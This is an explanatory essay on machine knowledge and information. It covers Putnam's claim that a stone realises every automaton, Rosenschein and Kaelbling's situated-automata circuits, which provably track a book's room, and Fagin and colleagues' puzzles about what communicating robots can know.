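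In their example, automata 1 and 3 send numbers to automaton 2, which adds what it receives to its state. All three begin in state 0. Left alone, automaton 1 first sends a 2, so automaton 2 goes straight from 0 to 2 and only rises after that. It will never be in state 1. But if automaton 1 had sent a 1 first, automaton 2 would have reached state 1, so automaton 1 can put it there. Automaton 3 cannot, because nothing it sends will stop that first 2 from arriving. (Strictly, these automata are not finite, since they count upwards without limit, but the first step settles all three claims.)

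What an automaton can do in this sense depends on its place in the system, and any other automaton in the same place could do the same. McCarthy and Hayes admit that this is odd when applied to people. If we cut the lines at somebody's joints, that person can jump over a building, because some sequence of joint movements would do it. If we cut between the nerves and the muscles, the muscles' limits count, so the person can no longer make the jump but can still ride a unicycle. If there were an "organ of will" that only made decisions and left the rest of the brain to carry them out, we could cut there and say that somebody cannot dial the President's secret number because they don't know it. McCarthy and Hayes think that several of these different answers are useful.

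The answers also depend on how we divide the world into automata. McCarthy and Hayes imagine two Martians watching a meeting. One sees several people, while the other groups all the heads into one automaton and all the bodies into another. The first Martian can point out that when the meeting ends, each head will leave with its own body. McCarthy and Hayes also use a counting argument to show that few automata split into parts that exchange only a few signals, so an automaton that splits neatly in one way is very unlikely to split equally neatly in another. They conclude that our usual division of the world into people and things almost certainly has an objective, preferred status.

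The point about heads and bodies is more convincing than the counting, which they did not carry out in detail. An arrangement that is rare among all possible automata may not be rare in a world like ours, where neat divisions at one scale often contain neat divisions at another, as people contain organs and offices contain departments. Still, a preferred division doesn't have to be the only good one, and the argument does count against the wilder alternatives.

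### A stone that counts to seven

Hilary Putnam helped found functionalism, the view that mental states are defined by their causal roles, and in the 1960s he compared minds to automata. He later turned against functionalism. In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), he argues that every ordinary open system realises every finite automaton. Practically everything is an open system, meaning that its surroundings can affect it.

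Suppose we send the pulse counter one pulse a minute for seven minutes. Its states are then O, E, O, E, O, E, O. During the same seven minutes, light, warmth and gravity from outside keep slightly changing a stone in a garden, so its complete physical condition never repeats. Let s₁ be the range of conditions the stone passes through in the first minute, s₂ the range in the second, and so on up to s₇. If we define "being in O" as being in s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇, and "being in E" as being in s₂, s₄ or s₆, then the stone has gone through the same sequence of states as the counter.

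One might object that the counter's states cause one another, whereas the stone's merely follow in order. Putnam answers that the laws of physics link the stone's conditions too. Its condition in one minute, together with everything acting on its surface, determines its condition in the next. The same method works for any sequence of states. Putnam makes a weaker claim about automata with inputs and outputs, because a stone does not give the right outputs. He claims that anything with the right inputs and outputs realises every automaton that shares them. But this would mean that functionalism adds nothing to behaviourism.

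In "Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?" (1996), the philosopher David Chalmers replies that a table of transitions is a list of conditionals. It gives the next state for every state and every input, including inputs that never arrive. The counter was in E after the second minute, and if the third pulse had not come, it would have stayed in E. Nothing about the stone corresponds to this conditional. If a cloud had passed over in the third minute, the stone would have been in a condition that Putnam's definitions do not cover. To realise the counter, the stone would have to match the whole table, and it matches only one run.

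Chalmers also saw that this requirement is easier to meet than it looks. Suppose an object contains a clock, a part that runs through a fixed series of conditions whatever happens, and a dial that stays where somebody sets it. For any automaton without inputs, we can let each dial setting stand for one possible starting state, and label each combination of clock reading and dial setting with the state the automaton would have reached by that time from that start. The labels are correct for starts that never happened as well as for the one that did. Many objects have clocks and dials in this sense, but few of them seem to compute much.

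When there are inputs, a complete record of them can take the clock's place. A machine could punch a hole in a paper tape for every pulse, keep all the tape, and work out its report by going through all the holes. We can label each possible tape E or O and say that the machine realises the pulse counter. But we could equally label each tape with the remainder when the number of holes is divided by four, and then the same machine realises a four-state counter that also reports odd and even.

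The Myhill-Nerode theorem shows why the first labelling is legitimate. If a machine would give the right report after every possible history, it can never be in the same physical condition after an odd number of pulses as after an even number. Its conditions must therefore fall into two groups that follow the counter's table. This is a fact about the machine, not just about how we describe it, and it isn't true of the stone. Once we have fixed what counts as a pulse, what counts as a report and when the history began, Putnam's argument fails against the pulse counter, or any automaton that has no more states than its behaviour requires.

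The objection is stronger against claims about how a machine produces its behaviour. The four-state labelling adds structure that the reports do not require, and nothing so far shows that the tape machine has it. This matters for using automata as models of minds. The philosopher R. J. Nelson credited Arthur Burks with convincing him that finite automata with outputs can model all natural human functions. In "Behaviorism Is False" (1969), Nelson argued that a description of stimuli and responses leaves out the internal states that produce the responses, since two automata can behave identically and still have different tables. If any machine with the right behaviour and a good enough record realises both tables, such machines do not differ in the way Nelson's argument requires.

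Chalmers's remedy is to divide the automaton's states into parts and require a separate part of the physical system for each. An ordinary four-state counter has two switches. The first flips at every pulse, and the second flips whenever the first returns to zero. The tape machine has many separate holes but no part that behaves like either switch, so it no longer qualifies. McCarthy and Hayes's definition of "can" provides a practical test. We disconnect the first switch, send our own signals along its outgoing line, and see whether the second switch flips when it should.

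This again raises the Martians' question of what counts as a part. The answer is fairly clear for a circuit whose wires one can cut, but much less clear for a brain, where Putnam's challenge still has some force.

Even a perfect realisation of the automaton does not determine what the pulses come from, just as the thermostat's mechanism could have been used for a water tank instead. State O carries information about visitors to a museum only if a turnstile sends the counter one pulse for each visitor. Defining a machine's states by what they imply about the world therefore requires describing the world as well as the machine.

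## A robot circuit designed to track its surroundings

A robot's designer knows in advance what the machine's states should mean and needs a circuit whose states have those meanings. In the 1980s, the computer scientists Stanley Rosenschein and Leslie Kaelbling developed situated-automata theory to design such circuits, first at the research institute SRI and later at Teleos Research in Palo Alto.

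### Stored sentences

Rosenschein (1985), in *Formal Theories of Knowledge in AI and Robotics*, objects to AI's usual view of machine knowledge at the time. On that view, a machine knows a fact if its state encodes the fact as a sentence in a formal language, or if that sentence follows from other encoded sentences by the rules of a suitable logic.

Suppose a robot has to keep track of a book that starts in room 1 and changes room exactly when a bell rings. A robot built in the usual way would store the sentence in(book, room1) and a general rule about the bell and the book. When the bell rang, its program would record the ring, derive in(book, room2) and delete the old sentence. This is manageable for one book, but a robot that has to act quickly in a busy building may need thousands of sentences, and deriving new ones while keeping them all consistent can take too long.

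Rosenschein defines knowledge as a relation between the state of a machine and the state of its environment over time. In *The Synthesis of Digital Machines with Provable Epistemic Properties*, Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1986) argue that under this definition a machine can satisfy a standard logic of knowledge without storing logical formulas, although its designer still uses logic to reason about it.

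### What a value implies

Rosenschein gives the fullest definitions in a 1989 paper, which is included as an appendix to Rosenschein and Kaelbling's *The Synthesis of Intelligent Real-Time Systems* (1990). A system consists of locations, such as the registers of a circuit, and each location has a value at each moment. A world w is a complete trajectory of these values, and w(a, t) is the value of location a at time t. The possible worlds are the trajectories that obey the laws of nature and the machine's operating rules.

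A condition, such as "the book is in room 1", is the set of all pairs (w, t) at which it holds. One condition implies another if every pair in the first is also in the second. The information in value v of location a is then

M(v) = {(w, t) : w(a, t) = v},

the set of all world-time points at which a has that value. Location a carries the information that p if it has some value v and M(v) implies p.

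Suppose for now that a register always holds the number of the book's room, and that a ring at one moment moves the book by the next moment. If we look only at moments 0, 1 and 2, then only rings at moments 0 and 1 matter, so there are four possible worlds.

| Bell rings at | Register at moment 0 | At moment 1 | At moment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither moment | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| moment 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
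| moment 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| both | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The register holds 1 at eight of the twelve points in the table, and those eight make up M(1). The book is in room 1 at all eight, so a register holding 1 carries the information that the book is in room 1. It doesn't carry the information that the bell has never rung, because one of the eight points comes after two rings.

The definition extends to several locations. If one register holds u and another holds v, the pair carries whatever follows from both conditions together, that is, from the intersection of the two sets. A register that tracks the book and another that tracks the light in room 1 may jointly carry the information that the book is in a lit room, although neither does so alone. Adding a second register never removes information the first one carried, a property Rosenschein calls spatial monotonicity. This lets engineers design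 parts of a robot separately.

### Why this knowledge obeys S5

Epistemic logics are formal logics of knowledge and belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) describes the usual kind, in which an operator K stands for "the agent knows that". The epistemic logic S5 adds the following principles to ordinary logic:

- Whatever an agent knows is true.
- If an agent knows p, and knows that p implies q, it knows q.
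- If an agent knows p, it knows that it knows p.
- If an agent doesn't know p, it knows that it doesn't know p.
- An agent knows every theorem of the logic.

Information in Rosenschein's sense satisfies all five principles because the values of a location sort the world-time points into groups, one for each value. The location carries p at a point exactly when p holds throughout that point's group. Each point belongs to its own group, so if the location carries p at a point, p is true there, which gives the first principle. If p and "p implies q" both hold throughout a group, so does q. A theorem holds everywhere, so it holds throughout every group.

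The third and fourth principles follow because all the points in a group share the same group. If p holds at every point in the group, then "the register carries p" is also true at every point. If p fails at one or more points, then "the register does not carry p" is true at every point in the group.

Under this definition of knowledge, a register with two possible values knows what it knows and what it doesn't. McCarthy found no beliefs about beliefs in a thermostat, because he wanted such beliefs to help explain the machine's behavior. The definition attributes them to the register automatically, although no part of the register examines any other part.

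### Deriving the circuit

To build a register that tracks the book, a designer first decides what each value should mean. Let I(v) be the condition that state value v is supposed to guarantee, and let J(u) be the condition that input value u guarantees. Rosenschein also uses M for these conditions, but I(v) begins as the designer's intention, while M(v) is a fact about the finished machine.

The designer then describes the world using a condition φ₀, which holds at moment 0 in every possible world, and a function S. For any condition p, S(p) is what must hold one moment after p does. In our example, φ₀ is "the book is in room 1", and S turns "the book is in room 1 and the bell is ringing" into "the book is in room 2".

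The machine may not have a value for every condition, so the designer also needs a function R that maps each condition p to the closest available value. R(p) is the value with the most specific intended meaning that p implies. For the book, the three values 1, 2 and "?" are enough. The intended meaning of "?" is always true, so it gives no information. It is needed because R must be defined even for conditions such as "the bell is ringing", which don't determine which room the book is in.

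The starting value v₀ and the update rule f now follow:

v₀ = R(φ₀)

f(u, v) = R(S(J(u) ∩ I(v))).

The update rule uses what the input and the old state together imply to derive what must be true one moment later, then stores the value that matches this most closely. The book's state starts at 1. If the state is 1 and the bell is silent, the book will still be in room 1 at the next moment, so the state stays at 1. If the bell rings, the book will be in room 2, so the state changes to 2. The other cases work the same way.

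| Present state | Next state if silent | Next state if ringing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| ? | ? | ? |

A machine that starts in state 1 can never reach "?", so we can leave that row out. The remaining two-state table is the same as the pulse counter's, with "room 1" in place of "even" and "room 2" in place of "odd".

If we code room 1 as 0, room 2 as 1 and a ring as 1, the circuit needs only an exclusive-or gate and a delay. The gate outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. One input comes from the bell sensor, and the other is the present state. The delay holds the gate's output for one moment and then supplies it as the new state.

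In their 1986 paper, Rosenschein and Kaelbling analyse machines at this level, treating gates and delays as agents among which information flows. The wire from the bell carries information about whether the bell is ringing, and the delay's output carries information about which room the book is in now. The gate's output carries information about which room the book will be in at the next moment, although the gate has no memory and nothing in the circuit resembles a prediction written as a sentence.

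### Why the states stay true

Rosenschein's 1989 paper proves by induction on time that, under this construction, the intended meaning of the circuit's current state is true at every moment in every possible world.

At moment 0, the state is R(φ₀). The condition φ₀ is true then, and R always returns a value whose meaning follows from its input condition, so the meaning of the starting state is also true.

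Now suppose the state v has a true meaning at moment t, and that the input is u. If the sensor is reliable, J(u) is also true, so

(w, t) is in J(u) ∩ I(v).

By the definition of S, what must follow does follow, so

(w, t + 1) is in S(J(u) ∩ I(v)).

R can weaken this condition but can't add anything false to it, so

(w, t + 1) is in I(f(u, v)).

The state at moment t + 1 is f(u, v), so that state has a true meaning too. In terms of the earlier definition, M(v) implies I(v) for every value v, so each state carries at least the information its designer wanted it to carry.

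If the designer's description, φ₀ and S, leaves out some true facts about the world, the states will be less informative but still true. Rosenschein has to allow for such omissions because the machine is part of the world, so the set of possible worlds isn't settled until somebody has chosen the machine. But the proof depends on the assumptions about the sensor and the starting condition, and on the rule about the bell. If any of these is false, the states can be false too.

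### Many books and wet ground

A circuit for one book can be built without a theorem, but for larger problems Rosenschein wrote a compiler called Ruler that derives the circuit from a written description of the world. Wooldridge (1994), in a survey page titled *Rosenschein and Kaelbling*, quotes Kaelbling's example of what a programmer gives the compiler. The programmer states what an input means ("whenever bit 1 is on, it is raining"), a fixed fact (rain makes the ground wet) and a rule of change (wet ground stays wet until the sun comes out), then asks for an output bit that is on only if the ground is wet.

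If a second input bit signals sunshine, the resulting circuit can turn its output on when the rain bit comes on and keep it on until the sunshine bit comes on. An output that is off has the same empty meaning as "?". It does not mean that the ground is dry, since a puddle may well survive the first few minutes of sun.

The Ruler compiler searches for proofs about what will hold at the next moment and turns each one it finds into part of a circuit. All the symbolic reasoning happens before the robot is switched on. If the programmer stops the compiler early, the circuit is still correct, though it may carry less information than it could have. Rosenschein's 1989 paper reports that the method was tractable in a few small tests on tracking and grouping objects. He also concedes that some languages for describing the world are so expressive that no procedure could solve the problem in general,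 so Ruler uses a restricted language.

Rosenschein, Burns and colleagues (1993) point out in *Acting to Gain Information* that a machine that forgot nothing relevant would need a state for every set of environment states that might still be possible. For one book in two rooms, only three such sets are worth considering: room 1, room 2, and either. But forty books can be arranged in two rooms in about a trillion ways, and the machine would need a bit for each arrangement to record whether it was still possible.

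Forty separate registers with three values each would take only eighty bits, but they would lose some information. If the robot learned that the atlas and the dictionary were in the same room, but not which room, it would have to store "?" for both. Rosenschein and colleagues recommend approximations like this, in which the machine stores the smallest available set that contains all the real possibilities. The designer decides which distinctions are worth the extra circuitry.

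### Everything that follows

A register that carries p also carries every logical consequence of p. Philosophers call this property logical omniscience, and it is hard to reconcile with what we ordinarily mean by knowledge. The lecture notes *Epistemic Logic* observe that the rule that one knows every theorem seems true only of God. Yet under the definition, the book circuit, which has a single bit of memory, knows every theorem of arithmetic.

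The consequences for particular facts are just as awkward. If someone types 8,633 into a calculator, the register that holds the number carries the information that 8,633 is the product of 89 and 97, because this is true in every possible world where the register has that value. By the same reasoning, a computer that spends a year factoring a much longer number would know no more at the end than at the beginning.

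Rosenschein and Kaelbling accept something close to this. In "Action and Planning in Embedded Agents", another paper in their 1990 report, they describe computing a function as "a form of forgetting", because a function can only preserve or lose the information in its input. In the same way, the firing of McCulloch and Pitts's neuron may not show which other neuron excited it.

They reply that knowledge in this sense belongs to the designer's analysis, as Fagin and colleagues also held, and that the theory has another way to describe what computation achieves. Different locations can hold information in different forms. The calculator's register might hold 8,633 as a single number, while a combination lock needs the two factors on separate dials. Both may carry the same information about the factors, but only the lock has them in a form that will open a door. A translation circuit takes the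 value in the first form and produces the closest value in the second. Rosenschein noted in 1989 that a circuit only two gates deep can compute any such translation between finite sets of values, but that the number of gates grows exponentially in the worst case.

This answer works well for an engineer, who can ask both what information a location carries and how much circuitry it would take to use it. But it doesn't justify the word "knows", because when we say that somebody knows the factors of a number, we usually mean that they can do something with them, and Rosenschein's definition leaves that out. The textbook *Reasoning About Knowledge* has a chapter on the problem, and one of the responses it covers is to list explicitly what an agent knows. That avoids omniscience, but it brings back something much like the stored sentences that Rosenschein wanted to do without.

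### A missed ring

The first principle of S5 rules out false knowledge, so it seems to rule out misrepresentation too. Suppose a passing lorry drowns out the bell just as somebody carries the book to room 2. The circuit stays in state 1. At the next ring the book returns to room 1 and the circuit moves to state 2. The circuit will now be wrong at every moment until the sensor misses another ring. (The circuit for wet ground is more forgiving, since the next shower puts it right.)

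As with the bucket over the lamp's sensor, this never counts as false information under the theory. The possible worlds either exclude missed rings, which puts this history outside the theory, or allow them at any time, in which case state 1 carries no information about the book's room.

We can still describe the error using the intended meaning. I(1) was "the book is in room 1", but after the lorry passes, the circuit is in state 1 and the book is not in room 1. This resembles Dretske's account of error, except that here the state's function comes from the designer.

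Another response is to drop the requirement of a perfect correlation. Rosenschein and a visiting student, Michal Irani, developed a version of the theory in which a state need only make a condition probable. State 1 can then be good evidence that the book is in room 1, even if the book is occasionally elsewhere when that state occurs.

Probabilities don't combine as strict information does. Suppose that at 1,000 moments when the circuit is in state 1, the book is in room 1 at 950 and in room 2 at 50. The designer reasonably labels state 1 "the book is in room 1, with probability 95 per cent". A colleague then adds a camera in room 2 that signals when it detects a book. It signals at 45 of the 50 moments when the book is there, and by mistake at 5 of the other 950. When the circuit is in state 1 and the camera signals, the book is in room 1 at only 5 of those 50 moments, or 10 per cent.

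If the information were strict, the camera could only have narrowed the set of possibilities, so anything true throughout the larger set would have stayed true throughout the smaller one. But with probabilities, new evidence can overturn a conclusion that was correct for the first component alone. Engineers therefore can't settle what one component means before building the next, and being able to work that way was the theory's main practical attraction.

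Rosenschein and Irani proposed a remedy they called stable probabilities. The designer states bounds on how probable certain conditions are, given only part of the machine's state, and a prototype program derived circuits from those bounds. In the book example, because of the camera, no useful lower bound on the probability of "room 1" can hold regardless of what the other components show. The designer would have to include the camera in the reasoning from the start or settle for a weaker claim.

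Rosenschein and colleagues suggest a simpler method for some cases. The machine assigns a confidence to each value and keeps adding uncertain information until two pieces conflict, then resets that value to "?". In the example, the camera's signal would make the robot abandon its estimate of the book's position. This is sensible if new evidence arrives often and conflicts appear quickly, but it is a rule of thumb and lacks the guarantee that the inductive proof gave.

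The probabilities also depend on what the robot does. If it picks up the book whenever it is in state 1, it changes how often the book is in room 1 when the circuit is in that state. The designer therefore can't finish the part that perceives before deciding how the robot will act, and can't choose the best actions without knowing what the robot will perceive. The strict version has the same circularity, but there the designer can often prove something true without considering what the robot will do.

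### Whose meaning it is

Rosenschein and colleagues argue that their approach handles meaning better than symbolic AI does, because designers of symbolic systems decide somewhat arbitrarily what the symbols denote, while the states of a situated automaton have an objective relation to the environment. The argument has some merit. If a designer mislabels state 1 as "room 2" on the diagram, M(1) stays the same, and anyone who knows the possible worlds can find the mistake.

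The designer's purposes still enter through the choice of what to track, and Rosenschein makes them part of the theory when he says that the values in a machine matter because they mean something to the designer. He and Kaelbling treat goals similarly. They define a machine as having the goal p if it carries the information that p implies Nirvana, their name for a fixed top-level goal chosen by the designer. They acknowledge the odd result that every machine always has an impossible condition as one of its goals, because an impossible condition implies everything.

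In *Robots and Representations*, Bickhard wants a stricter account, on which a representation is true or false "for the system itself". He thinks that such representation arises in robots through their interaction with the world. The book circuit doesn't meet that standard. When it misses a ring, nothing in the circuit registers the error, and only someone who knows both the state and the book's position can tell. A robot that went to room 1, failed to find the book and corrected its own state would come closer, though its standard of success would still come from outside, as it does for the thermostat that learns.

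Vera and Simon, defending symbolic AI, raise a different objection. Discussing the wider movement known as situated action, they maintain that the systems its supporters usually put forward are themselves "thoroughly symbolic". A register whose value stands for a room could certainly be called a symbol, but it matters more whether the machine has sentences whose parts it can recombine, and the book circuit has no such sentences.

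That difference shrinks as the tasks become harder. A later design by Rosenschein's group, called Percm, tracks a changing collection of objects by storing a graph labelled with each object's properties and the relations between objects. If two entries turn out to describe the same object, Percm merges them. Such a graph is much more like a set of sentences than like an exclusive-or gate. Kaelbling (1993), in *Representation and Learning in Situated Agents*, argues that symbolic representations are often inefficient and hard to keep correct, but accepts that they are preferable in some cases.

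A more basic problem is that, even in the smallest circuit, Rosenschein's theory leaves no fact about whether state 1 represents the book or the bell. State 1 carries the information that the book is in room 1 and that the bell has rung an even number of times. Since the book changes room exactly when the bell rings, both conditions hold at the same world-time points. Rosenschein defines a condition as a set of such points, so in his theory they are the same condition. They differ only if we admit worlds in which somebody can move the book without ringing the bell, and then state 1 carries information about the bell alone.

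## Two machines exchanging messages, and the range of possible worlds

State 1 of the book circuit therefore stops carrying the information that the book is in a particular room if, say, a cleaner sometimes moves the book next door without ringing the bell. This changes what can happen in the building but not the circuit.

Suppose instead that the librarian has chained the book to a shelf in room 1, so that "The book is in room 1" is true at every moment in every possible world. It is then true whenever the circuit is in state 1, but also whenever the circuit is in state 2, which the designer chose to mean room 2, and whenever a stone in the garden is warm. By our definition, every state of every object therefore carries the information that the book is in room 1.

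Both results hold because narrowing the set of possible worlds can only remove points where p might have failed. Narrowing the set therefore never takes away information about the surroundings, and widening it never adds any.

Dretske's definition in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1983) avoids the absurd result about the stone. It says that a signal carries the information that p only if, given what the receiver already knows, the signal makes the probability of p equal to 1 and that probability would have been lower without it. The chained book was certain to be in room 1 anyway, so neither the stone nor the circuit carries the information that it is there. This second condition does not resolve the case of the cleaner, however.

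### What Alice cannot know

With two machines, the set of possible worlds also affects what each can know about the other's knowledge. Fagin and colleagues imagine two robots, Alice and Bob, that observe their surroundings and then exchange messages. The robots never forget anything and send only honest messages, and each message arrives promptly or not at all. Let p be the statement that it is raining in San Francisco at some fixed time.

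Now suppose that Alice doesn't know whether it is raining, but she does know that one of the following is true:

- It is raining, and Bob knows that it is.
- It is not raining, and Bob doesn't know that it isn't.

This state of knowledge is consistent with S5, the logic that external knowledge obeys, but Alice can never get into it. Suppose she is in it and the weather is dry. Then neither robot knows that it is dry. But Bob could honestly send the message "I don't know that it's raining". Alice knows that he would know if it were raining, so she could conclude that it is dry. The robots would then have discovered, by talking alone, something that neither knew beforehand, which is impossible. So it must be raining. The same argument applies to every situation in which Alice has the same information, so it is raining in all of them. But that means Alice knows it is raining, which contradicts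 our starting point.

The argument looks as if it should work for any fact p. Fagin and colleagues give three cases in which it fails.

In one of them, p is "the communication line between us is up". The line is up, Alice sends "Hello", and Bob receives it, so he knows that the line is up. Alice doesn't know whether her message arrived. If the line were down, Bob would have heard nothing, and he couldn't tell whether the line had failed or Alice hadn't written. Alice is therefore in the state that seemed impossible. The proof fails because it assumed that she could receive Bob's message "I don't know p", and she can't receive anything if the line is down. Rain is a safe example only if storms never interrupt the line.

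We can restore Bob's reply by giving the robots two lines. The line from Bob to Alice always works, and p is now the proposition that the line from Alice to Bob is up. After Alice's "Hello" arrives, she is in the same state as before. This time, if her line were down, Bob could tell her that he didn't know whether it was up, and she would learn that it was down. The proof now fails because it assumed that robots with no initial knowledge of p can't acquire any by exchanging messages. Here they can, because whether "Hello" arrives depends on p, so sending it tests the line.

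In Fagin and colleagues' remaining case, p is again an ordinary fact, but Bob can forget. Alice knows that if Bob learns that p is true, he will always remember it, but if he learns that p is false, he may forget. In fact p is true and Bob knows it. He sends "Either I know that p is true or I know that it is false", and then "I don't know that p is false". Alice is then in the supposedly impossible state again, because she can't tell whether p is true and Bob still knows it, or p is false and he has forgotten.

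### The missing combination

Another example shows what the impossibility proof requires. Suppose a weather office texts exactly one of the two robots when it rains and neither when it is dry.

| Weather | Alice receives | Bob receives |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | nothing | a text |
| Rain | a text | nothing |
| Dry | nothing | nothing |

If Alice receives nothing, she is in the puzzling state from the start. Either it is raining and Bob has the text, or it is dry and Bob can't rule out that Alice has it.

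She can be in this state only because the table has no row in which it rains and both receive nothing. If the office sometimes forgot to text anyone, it might be raining without Bob knowing, and Alice could no longer be sure of her either-or. Fagin and colleagues prove that such a row can never be missing if three assumptions hold:

- **Cumulative knowledge.** A robot's present state always determines which states it has been through.
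- **Independent observations.** In any given surroundings, whatever Alice might initially observe can occur together with whatever Bob might initially observe.
- **Independent transitions.** After the initial observations, the surroundings have no effect on what happens to the robots.

To see why, suppose it is dry and each robot, taken separately, is in a state it could also be in if it were raining. Because Alice never forgets, her present state determines what she first observed, so she could have made that observation in the rain. The same is true of Bob. We assumed that their observations are independent, so they could both have made them on the same rainy day. The weather has no effect after that, so the same messages could have followed and led both robots to their present states. So there is a possible world in which it is raining and both robots are in those states, which is the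 missing row.

Each example breaks one of the assumptions. The weather office makes the observations depend on each other, the unreliable lines let the surroundings affect the messages, and Bob forgets, so his knowledge isn't cumulative.

The S5 axioms are true in all these systems, but they may not be the only general truths about knowledge there. If all three assumptions hold, we also need an axiom about what the robots would know if they pooled their information, which Fagin and colleagues call implicit knowledge. Let e be a complete description of the relevant surroundings, and write I for pooled knowledge, K_A for Alice's and K_B for Bob's. The axiom is

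I(not e) → K_A(not e) or K_B(not e).

Under the axiom, if the robots could rule out e by pooling what they know, at least one of them can already rule it out alone. The weather office violates this on dry days, because the robots could together work out from the absence of any text that it isn't raining, but neither can alone. Cooperation can still be useful when the axiom holds. If snow is also possible, Alice might rule out snow and Bob might rule out rain, and together they would know that it is dry.

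If we drop any one of the three assumptions, we need no extra axiom, and every state of knowledge that S5 permits can occur in some system. If we keep all three and also assume that the system is deterministic, we need yet another axiom.

A different restriction applies when the "surroundings" are only the starting values of variables inside the machines. The machines' initial states then jointly determine the surroundings, and if the machines never forget, their later states do too. Whatever is true is therefore implicit knowledge, which S5 alone doesn't guarantee. But if we talk only about what individual machines know, we need no new axiom, because that language can't express the restriction.

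A machine that never forgets generally needs unlimited memory, since it must keep a record of every message it has sent and received. Fagin and colleagues therefore treat the finite-state machine as the standard example of a machine that forgets. The book circuit forgets after only two rings, when it returns to state 1 and nothing in it shows that it was in state 2. A finite machine can have cumulative knowledge only if its interactions are limited enough for it to store their whole history. For finite circuits in general, S5 is the complete logic of external knowledge, although Rosenschein's proof shows only that such knowledge obeys S5.

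### Who decides what is possible

The same program and the same record of messages can therefore give Alice different knowledge, depending on whether the lines can fail and whether Bob can forget. Fisher and Immerman (1985), in *Foundations of Knowledge for Distributed Systems*, similarly found that considering different sets of global states produces notions of knowledge with fundamentally different properties. Somebody has to choose the set, and the designer is an obvious candidate.

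In Rosenschein's theory, the possible worlds are those that satisfy the constraints the designer intends, some of which concern other parts of the machine. Suppose the robot containing the book circuit is the only thing in the building that can move the book. If its program always rings the bell when it moves the book, the state of the circuit carries the book's location. Reprogramming the robot's arm to move books silently would remove that information without changing the circuit. Rosenschein and Kaelbling make the general point that the more constrained the rest of the system is, the more a designer can deduce from a signal.

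A specification can still be false. If the designer has forgotten about the cleaner, the proof that the circuit tracks the book remains valid, but it applies to a building without a cleaner. Ignoring such a possibility is sometimes convenient, and *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) discusses when it is safe to assume knowledge that doesn't strictly hold. The condition, called internal knowledge consistency, is roughly that no component will ever receive information that conflicts with the assumption. Ignoring the cleaner meets this condition as long as the circuit's only input is the bell, because any sequence of states the circuit goes through could also have occurred without a silent move. The designer will then find no contradictions inside the machine, but somebody sent to fetch the book may still go to the wrong room.

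We could instead leave the choice to the laws of nature and to whatever conditions are normal. David Israel, who worked at SRI with Rosenschein, takes this view in an appendix to Moore and Israel's *Knowledge Representation and Natural-Language Semantics* (1986). His example is a hydrangea whose red flowers carry the information that the soil in which it first grew was rich in iron. Two red hydrangeas standing side by side each carry information about their own original soil, even if somebody has since moved them. The regularity holds only under suitable background conditions. Unsupported heavy objects fall towards the earth, but not inside an orbiting spaceship. Similarly, a red hydrangea may not indicate iron in what Israel calls "weird environments".

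Israel concludes that information is relative to regularities and circumstances, but not a matter of whim. He compares it to the sentence "I am taller than you", which different speakers can use to make different claims, but which no speaker can make true just by choosing to. His own example of hydrangeas also illustrates this. Botanists attribute their colour mainly to soil acidity and available aluminium, not iron. If they are right, red hydrangeas never carried the information he ascribed to them.

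Dretske's 1981 book, *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, describes the background in more detail. A boiler attendant reads the pressure from a gauge, and Dretske thinks nobody would hesitate to say that the attendant knows the pressure. But the position of the pointer also depends on the spring inside the gauge. If the spring might have weakened, the same reading could occur at a different pressure. Dretske calls the state of the spring a channel condition if it is stable enough that there is no relevant possibility of it being different. The reading then carries information about the boiler and none about the spring. If springs of this make often weaken, the spring's state is no longer a channel condition, and the attendant has to check the spring separately.

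Suppes (1983), in *Probability and information*, objects that the boiler example ignores measurement error. Dretske could reply that a reading of 150 carries only the information that the pressure is close to 150. But if very large errors are rare rather than impossible, even that isn't certain, and he must treat such errors as irrelevant too. He can't settle for a high probability, because he thinks any threshold would be arbitrary. If we draw a ball at random from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones, we don't know that it is red. So he needs to exclude some possibilities completely. Jäger (2004), in *Skepticism, Information, and Closure*, notes that Dretske accepts that no signal could rule out everything imaginable, such as a deceptive demon.

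### An inspector's question

Perhaps, then, the range depends on the interests of whoever is describing the machine. Dretske partly accepted this in the 1981 book, allowing that a possibility's relevance depends to some extent on the purposes of the people relying on the signal. For example, an inspector investigating an explosion may reasonably consider failures that the attendant ignores every morning.

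Contextualists, including Stewart Cohen, Keith DeRose and David Lewis, go further and hold that the truth of a claim that somebody knows something can depend on the standards in force where the claim is made. Dretske objects that we could then take away people's knowledge just by raising a doubt. This is a serious worry about people but a less serious one about gauges, because the inspector's question does not change the gauge. The reading carries the pressure relative to worlds with sound springs, but not relative to a larger set that includes worlds with weak ones, and both statements are true. The attendant and the inspector can still disagree about which set to use when running the boiler, and they can learn a lot by testing some springs.

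Jäger argues that Dretske's theory implies that perception carries the information that there is a material world, which Dretske denies it can do. If a signal makes it certain that an animal is a zebra, it must also make it certain that the animal isn't a cleverly painted mule. Jäger adds that this wasn't certain beforehand, because Dretske takes sceptical possibilities seriously. So the signal carries the information that the animal isn't a painted mule, and Jäger applies similar reasoning to perception and the material world.

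But the argument uses two different ranges. The signal makes "zebra" certain only if we have already excluded painted mules that would look the same. In that case "not a painted mule" was certain before the signal arrived, so by Dretske's definition the signal doesn't carry it. If we include the mules again, the signal no longer makes "zebra" certain. As with the chained book, Dretske's extra clause stops us from crediting a signal with something we had already assumed.

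### How arbitrary is the choice?

A critic might say that if we can choose the possible worlds, we can make any machine know anything. Suppose the garden stone happens to be warm exactly when the book is in room 1 for one whole year. If that year's history is the only possible world, the stone's temperature carries information about the book's location.

Dretske's requirement that information depend on lawful connections rules this out. In his example of four telephones, A happens to call B whenever C calls D, but the ringing of D's phone carries no information about A, because it would have rung even if A had stayed off the line. The range must therefore include things that could have happened but didn't, like the inputs that never arrived in the argument about Putnam's stone. It must also include what actually happens, since otherwise a state could carry the information that p when p is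 false. If the cleaner ever makes a silent move, for example, the range must include silent moves.

These requirements still leave many possible ranges, but the way a system was built can narrow them further. Suppose an engineer bolts the book to a motorised trolley and wires the motor to the same switch as the bell. Leaving out silent moves previously relied on an assumption about the cleaner's habits. The bolts and wiring now justify leaving them out, and would do so even if nobody had written a specification.

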